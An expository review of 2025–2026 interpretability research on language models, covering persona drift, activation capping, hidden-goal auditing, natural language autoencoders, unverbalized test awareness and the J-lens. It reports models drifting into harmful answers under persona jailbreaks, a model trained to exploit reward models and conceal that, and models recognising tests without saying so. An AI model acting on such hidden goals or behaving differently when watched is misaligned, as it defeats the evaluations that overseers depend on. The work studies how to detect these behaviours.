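Persona vectors measure one trait at a time, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each character answered 240 questions under five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per character. The researchers dropped answers in which the model didn't take on the role, averaged the activations for each character, and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most.

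The main direction was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between them. Characters such as ghosts and bards are at one end, and reviewers and consultants are at the other. The default Assistant sits almost at the extreme of the consultant end, while on the other main directions it is somewhere in the middle. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean activation of the fully played characters

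Steering models away from the Assistant persona made them more likely to take on another identity. When researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Part of this axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models and used it to steer the versions that had only been pretrained. The steered models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about religious purposes. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters the network could already represent.

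#### What makes a model drift

In the next experiment, other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when discussing code or editing text, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Typical triggers were a user revealing emotional distress, asking what an experience feels like for the model, or demanding that it stop hedging about its own nature.

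Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, although the term suggests a gradual slide. The message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. A conversation that becomes steadily more emotional can therefore look like drift even if the model has no tendency to keep moving by itself. In one test, practical questions brought a model back towards the Assistant after a jailbreak.

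Distance from the Assistant also correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers when the researchers gave a model a character to play and then asked it a harmful question. Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave such answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon was more likely to help with a harmful request.

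#### Limiting the drift

To keep a model near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only when its score on the axis falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the activation's score on the axis, and τ is the threshold. As an invented example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 5. The activation (2, 1) scores 2, which is 3 too low, so the formula adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores exactly 5. An activation that already scores 6 stays the same. Ordinary steering would push both.

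In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same evaluations, so the method might perform a little worse on new ones.

The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, a user who believed they were discovering a new form of AI consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it encouraged healthier behaviour and didn't support the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the messages as signs of serious distress. Most of the users in the study were simulated,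 and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model, so it isn't clear how often users of commercial chatbots encounter such drift.

### The same trait under a different persona

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model is acting as the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeated the extraction while models played other personas and got different vectors for the same trait. The direction for assertiveness, for example, changes somewhat with the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and were associated with differences in how well probes worked and how steering affected the models.

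A probe for deception that works well while the model is playing the Assistant may become unreliable when the model shifts to another character, which is when developers would most want a warning.

A direction can also keep predicting a model's preferences under a new persona while the kinds of tasks that score highly on it change. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose between thousands of pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict which tasks it preferred. Under the Assistant persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the resulting "preference vector". When the model played an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher on the same vector. A separate probe, built on a model that only encodes the content of text, didn't show this reversal, so the words of the conversation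 probably don't account for it.

The vector therefore seems to represent something like "good according to the current character", so a safety monitor that treated a high score on it as a good sign would badly misjudge a model playing a villain. Adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other controlled the choices of all six other personas tested, raising the chance of picking the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. But it predicted the evil character's unsteered preferences only weakly (r = 0.24), and probes remained biased towards the persona they were trained on. Personas share some, but not all, of the mechanisms behind their preferences.

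### Whose trait is it?

Emotion vectors largely track whoever is speaking, and the pain direction may too. Traits could likewise belong to at least three things: the network, the character it is playing, or whoever speaks next. For most of the traits described here, the evidence best supports the character. The same network can answer as a cautious assistant and then as a demon without any change to its weights, so neither set of traits describes the network as a whole.

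Some properties do belong to the network, which can know things that the character it plays does not. In an example Anthropic described in August 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to act as a preschool student and give the square root of 27. It said it didn't know and asked to play with blocks, but it answered correctly without the role-play instruction. The attribution graph showed that features for young children and for role-playing as a child increased the activity of "I don't know" features.

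Playing a character also differs internally from writing about one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared features in a small Gemma model when it answered as the Assistant, played a persona such as an English teacher or a dog, or wrote a story. After filtering, the Assistant shared 44 features with the role-played personas at a middle layer, but only seven with the stories. The personas kept a core of Assistant features and added their own style and content, whereas characters in stories lacked that core. A trait that appears in role-play might therefore come partly from the Assistant, which is less likely for a trait in a story.

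The researchers also found features that switch the model from the detached Assistant into immersed performance. These sometimes activated in the ordinary Assistant setting when users expressed strong emotions, and the Assistant then behaved theatrically. Lu and colleagues observed a similar drift in Llama, but it was gradual, whereas the change in Gemma was immediate.

### The persona selection model

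*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) combines many of these findings into one account. On this view, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, think it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as people do with characters in a novel, even if it is not reasonable to attribute them to the network.

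On this account, training on an answer should also make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who adds security flaws to code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, but someone who does so because the user requested it, perhaps for a lesson, is only being helpful. Training on the same insecure code with such a request added doesn't make the model broadly misaligned. This result fits the account well, but would be hard to explain if insecure code directly damaged the model.

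*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which characters behaved differently in response to some trigger. Afterwards, the Assistant copied the behaviour of the character who most resembled an assistant, even when the trigger came in the first message of a conversation.

The account is harder to test when models behave in ways no person would. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. Marks and colleagues think the network was trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. That may be right, but if any strange action can be explained as a bad portrayal, the account risks being impossible to disprove. It is most convincing where it makes a definite prediction about training.

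#### Is the Assistant all there is?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They describe several possibilities, which differ in whether anything besides the Assistant has goals that affect what the system does.

| View | What has goals besides the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing, since the network only simulates characters | Yes |
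| Faithful actor | Another character, who plays the Assistant accurately | Yes, as long as the actor stays in character |
| Unfaithful actor | Another character, who sometimes distorts the part | No |
| Narrative | The story the Assistant is in, which may be heading somewhere bad | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | Not entirely |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, whose goals may be alien | No |

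The last view is named after a fictional monster, which people often draw wearing a friendly mask. It is somewhat plausible because neural networks can learn to pursue goals without human characters to imitate, as those that taught themselves chess and Go did. The main argument against it is that a network that can already simulate people can satisfy its post-training more easily by reusing that ability.

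Current evidence weighs against the extreme views at both ends. A post-trained Claude model given text outside the format of a conversation usually continues the text much as a pretrained network would, with no sign of goals of its own. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences underlying all the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one. Their result is only weak evidence against the shoggoth view, because their probes might not detect preferences that rarely affect ordinary choices.

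Another experiment gives evidence against the strict operating system view, which implies that the network wouldn't favor either outcome for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words. Before post-training, the same network usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

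This could happen because the network is a shoggoth with the Assistant's preferences, because it has learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or because the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes. Repeating the test with a persona that prefers the harmful task could help explain the result. If the coin then favoured tails, the preference would seem to depend on the character rather than on fixed goals of the network.

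The router view may matter most for detecting bad traits. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system would still be deceiving its users. Because researchers extract a persona vector for dishonesty from answers in which a character lies, the vector might well miss this kind of deception.

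## Plans, hidden goals and unstated beliefs about being tested

Someone who intends to catch a train has the departure in mind before leaving home, and this affects when they pack and which road they take. A language model has an intention in a similar functional sense if it represents an outcome before it acts and this representation shapes its steps towards the outcome. Predicting the outcome isn't enough for this. After "Once upon a time", a probe might detect a prediction that the story will end happily, but this wouldn't show that the model writes the next sentence in order to reach that ending.

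Researchers tell the two apart by changing the represented outcome and checking whether the words leading up to it change too. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* turns this test into a strict definition of planning, in which one representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. In a simple example, features for "accountant" make a model write "an" rather than "a", and ablating them changes its output.

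### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The attribution graph suggested otherwise:

1. At "it", features for the sound of the word activate features for rhyming with it.
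2. At the line break, before the second line begins, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Partway through the line, the "rabbit" features help to produce the word "like", by promoting features that come before comparisons.
4. At the end of the line, they promote "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line leading up to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", at each position in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

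In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the next line with that word 70% of the time. The added word also changed the rest of the line. For example, the model originally followed a line about the moon's gentle light with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit.

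Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Planning also varies across models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied more than ten model sizes across the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In all three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information to write the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits like Haiku's in other models, while *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* finds that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

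Haiku's representation of a rhyme word comes close to an intention as defined above. The model forms it before starting the line, and replacing it changes the words that lead up to the rhyme. Replacing a mere forecast of the last word, which is what most of Ma and Rui's models have, wouldn't change the earlier words.

But this intention is very limited. Two candidate words are active at the line break, so the model seems to have narrowed its options without yet choosing one. More importantly, Haiku built a sentence around the supplied word "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". So the planned word controls the line, but there is no sign that the model checks whether the word still serves the purpose of the plan. It would be interesting to insert words in the middle of the line that make "rabbit" hard to reach, and see whether the model still finds a way to end on it.

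A target can also shape the steps of an argument. In one maths problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't compute that cosine, but the user claimed to have got 4 as the answer. The graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's answer, the working changed to match. A similar hint didn't have this effect when the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute.

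### A goal put there on purpose

These targets last for a line or a calculation. To study a longer-lasting goal, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and asked auditors to find it. The model's goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training.

The model first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and not to reveal this.

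The five remaining biases help distinguish a goal from a collection of habits. One was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The researchers never trained the model to write such verses, but it wrote them more often as training on the other biases continued. This suggests it had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

Auditors could see the odd behaviour but had to find the motivation behind it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some interpretability tools helped them succeed, but only by letting them trace the behaviour to the training data. In later automated audits, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The tool may therefore have helped mainly as a way to search for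 text that revealed the motivation. Such a search would be much less useful if the relevant data were rare or if no particular documents had caused the goal.

Lindsey and colleagues, who already knew the goal, examined how it worked inside the model. They found a feature that was active on documents about the invented study and in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they presented the same sentences without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem. Training seems to have tied the concept to the Assistant character.

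Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model answered a question about law schools and then told the user to call the emergency number if they saw a crime (42% of the time) or to vote (56%). Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

By contrast, when asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly through connections that bypassed the reward-model features. Suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph suggests that recommending chocolate had largely become a habit. The same model can thus do one odd thing mainly because of a goal and another mainly out of habit, and its answers alone wouldn't show which.

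### Turning activations into text

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a tool that can suggest it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one in May 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser gets a prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where the embedding of a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets of text.
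- The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and adds a learned conversion at the end.

If h is the original activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two activations. The reconstructor learns to do this directly from examples. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. Researchers report the result as

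fraction of variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on passages paired with Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from the style of those guesses.

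The descriptions became more informative during training on all five kinds of test, though the classification score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

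The method helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language.

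Researchers can also steer the model by editing the descriptions. Given the carrot couplet, Opus 4.6 produced descriptions at the line break that mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

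Inserting the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, odd answers became more common, although the edit contained no instruction to give one. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

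### The hidden goal again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden goal, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the documents about the Oxford study. Without access to the training data, auditors that could use the autoencoder found the underlying motivation in 12–15% of attempts, while those with other tools found it in less than 3%, Anthropic reports. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described in the autoencoder's output as a known bias of reward models.

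This is a real advance on tools that led back to the data, but most audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model turned up references to specific biases but not to reward models. When auditors could search the pretraining documents, searching worked well without the autoencoder.

Another reason for caution is that the verbaliser might have recalled the Oxford study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. It started as a copy of the model being audited, so it had learned about the study before its own training began. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but if it was recalled, it doesn't show that the goal was active at that moment. The feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in every conversation is better evidence that it was active.

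### Can the descriptions be trusted?

A verbaliser is a full language model and can write a convincing description of something that isn't there. For the carrot couplet, it mentioned the line "Wearing my white jacket", which doesn't appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the verbaliser's claims against the original text and found that false ones were common throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.6 showing that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and other entities, and 24% of claims about details.

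True claims were also more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns are too noisy to use for judging whether a particular claim is true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Smaller open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the text contradicted or did not support over 75% of the claims from four autoencoders Anthropic had released. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of it used the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell". Even so, a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description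 can evidently get most details wrong and still contain a lot of information. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Zhang and Turner tested how little reconstruction depends on whether the descriptions are true. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B in the usual way and another starting from deliberately false descriptions.

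| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two were almost equally good at reconstructing activations, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which matters a great deal for reconstruction. Training did remove useless additions. When every starting description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. This was a small model with little training data, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. But a good reconstruction score clearly doesn't show that a description is true.

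Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the objection more precise. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. The second is about what the activation does, and a false claim of this kind could score as well as a true one if it led the reconstructor to produce a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims against the text, so they tested only the first kind.

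This seems right, and it explains why the steering experiments matter more than the reconstruction scores. Šekrst and Geld point out that even in those experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" shows that the edited content affects the choice, but not whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

Later tests similarly suggest that an autoencoder's descriptions of a model's activations are better evidence of what the model represents than of why it acts. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people writing essays in English, the period of old prose and the age of bloggers. It was usually more accurate when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text, so the descriptions can't have been pure invention.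 But when the researchers used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They also cite research in which autoencoders didn't help predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Anthropic now commonly uses autoencoders to audit models before release, and in some cases the descriptions have suggested that a model was concealing something it had done.

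### Beliefs about being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Developers usually check for this by looking for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

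During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for unstated awareness of being tested. They took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It also showed awareness in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though it never mentioned being tested in these. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share, the rate was below 1%. In one transcript of the blackmail scenario, the model voiced no suspicion in its reasoning, but a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

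Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was higher on most tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they steered the model away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run the experiment.

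Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks. Their objection is strongest against the comparison with real use and the rewritten questions, because both change the prompt's style. The steering vector is more specific, because it came from a prompt that stated the model was being tested. But if researchers add a representation of testing and the verbaliser's description then mentions a test, this mainly shows that the verbaliser can decode what they added.

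The measure mistakenly flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. A model can represent the idea of a test because the user is talking about one, without believing that it is being tested itself, just as it can represent fear when reading about someone else's. Similarly, "Consistent with swebench task format" may describe a familiar kind of problem rather than a belief about being tested.

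The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario it gave a lower rate than the written reasoning did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer. But even descriptions taken right next to the model's remarks about a test didn't mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

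Probes have similar difficulties. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance). In over 93.9% of samples, the models didn't mention being tested. But using a probe to tell that a prompt came from a test doesn't establish that the model recognised it as one.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol gives researchers a label for each answer. When a system prompt emphasised the rule, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests. The model evidently responded much more to questions that look like an exam than to safety tests.

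Even so, they couldn't reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations using any of ten probes, the J-lens, or models trained to answer questions about activations. They had built all of these detectors on the original model, so the extra training may have changed the representation the detectors were meant to find. They didn't test natural language autoencoders. Researchers could use a model like this to check Šekrst and Geld's objection directly, with artificial prompts that it doesn't mark as tests and natural prompts that it does.

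## Which thoughts a model can report and reason with

People can describe some of what their brains are doing, such as planning a meal, but not how they keep their balance or parse a sentence. Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, offers an explanation. It holds that the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems. The person can then talk about that information, reason with it and act on it.

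Philosophers describe information as "access conscious" when it is available for report and reasoning. In 1995, Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. In blindsight, for example, people with damaged vision can guess where an object is more accurately than chance would predict, while reporting that they see nothing. Their brains use the visual information, but they have no conscious access to it. Because access consciousness is a purely functional notion, researchers can look for a similar division in a language model without deciding whether it experiences anything.

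Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of representations that the models can report, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that doesn't depend on them.

### The J-lens

The researchers first studied which thoughts a model can report. They looked for directions in its activations that make it more likely to say a particular word at some point, though not necessarily next.

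Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation at one layer for one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token and, through attention, at later ones. For a small change, the effect is roughly proportional, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The researchers computed this table on 1,000 passages and took the average:

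J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation for the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own final conversion into token scores, W_U:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

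The J-lens averages effects across passages, which separates directions that generally make a model more likely to say a word from directions whose effect depends on the passage. Suppose a small push along one direction changes the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three passages, an average of 2, while a push along another changes it by 6, −4 and −2, an average of 0. The J-lens would link only the first direction to "spider".

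The logit lens is the same calculation without J_ℓ. It assumes a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last one, which is roughly true only late in the network. For a question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" but produced meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens, an older method trained to predict the model's output, showed "red" almost from the start and skipped the intermediate steps. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding known intermediate steps on all six sets of prompts tested.

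### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation as a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all such sums. They call the difference between an activation and its approximation the non-J-space part of the activation.

The J-space has workspace-like content from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. After that, it mostly represents the next token. Before layer 38, the J-lens readings are noise, either because those layers contain nothing to report or because the J-lens can't read what they contain. Even in the middle layers, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

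About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but they don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words were present after the first few, including those it hadn't read yet, evidently because the J-space was representing the category. When the list moved on to another category, the animal words disappeared within a few items.

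### Reporting a thought and holding it in mind

In the simplest test of what a model can report, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer. When they exchanged the activation's values along the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

This result is close to guaranteed, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. A fairer test uses concept vectors derived differently, from the model's activations when a user asks about each concept. Only 6–7% of the variance of such a vector lies in the J-space. When the researchers swapped only that part, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. The J-space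 part also worked far better in concept injection, where researchers add a concept and ask the model what it notices.

To test deliberate control, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. As the model wrote "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange", "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

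These examples are weaker evidence of control than they seem, because merely mentioning the fruit or the sum, without any instruction to think about it, put the target in the J-space almost as often. Telling the model not to think about something left it about as present as mentioning it did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level, so the model has some control, though how much depends heavily on the wording.

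Better evidence comes from a test in which the model read JavaScript code and was told to imagine it was Python. The instruction strongly raised "python" in the J-lens. But it barely affected a probe for real Python code once the researchers had removed the probe's J-space component. The model could therefore represent the imagined language without losing track of the actual one.

### Reasoning without writing

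The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changed the answer directly, through a trace of "8" in the "spider" vector.

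The researchers again compared the J-space with the rest of the activation, this time using probes for the unspoken concept. The table shows the results next to those for report.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
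| The rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because the rest of the activation could affect the answer by putting the concept back into the J-space at a later layer. When the researchers prevented this, the rest of the activation lost most of its effect.

A model can use the J-space for some steps of an arithmetic problem and not others. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 more likely, which is 63 + 7. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

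### Using one thought in many ways

A workspace should make the same information available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same internal swap from "France" to "China" each time. The model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This would be hard to explain if it kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

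France is one of the best cases, though, and the evidence for flexible reuse is good for countries but patchy for other concepts. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The swap failed most often when the original concept was weak in the J-space beforehand. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words don't match the representations it uses.

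### What doesn't need the J-space

The fifth property is selectivity. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

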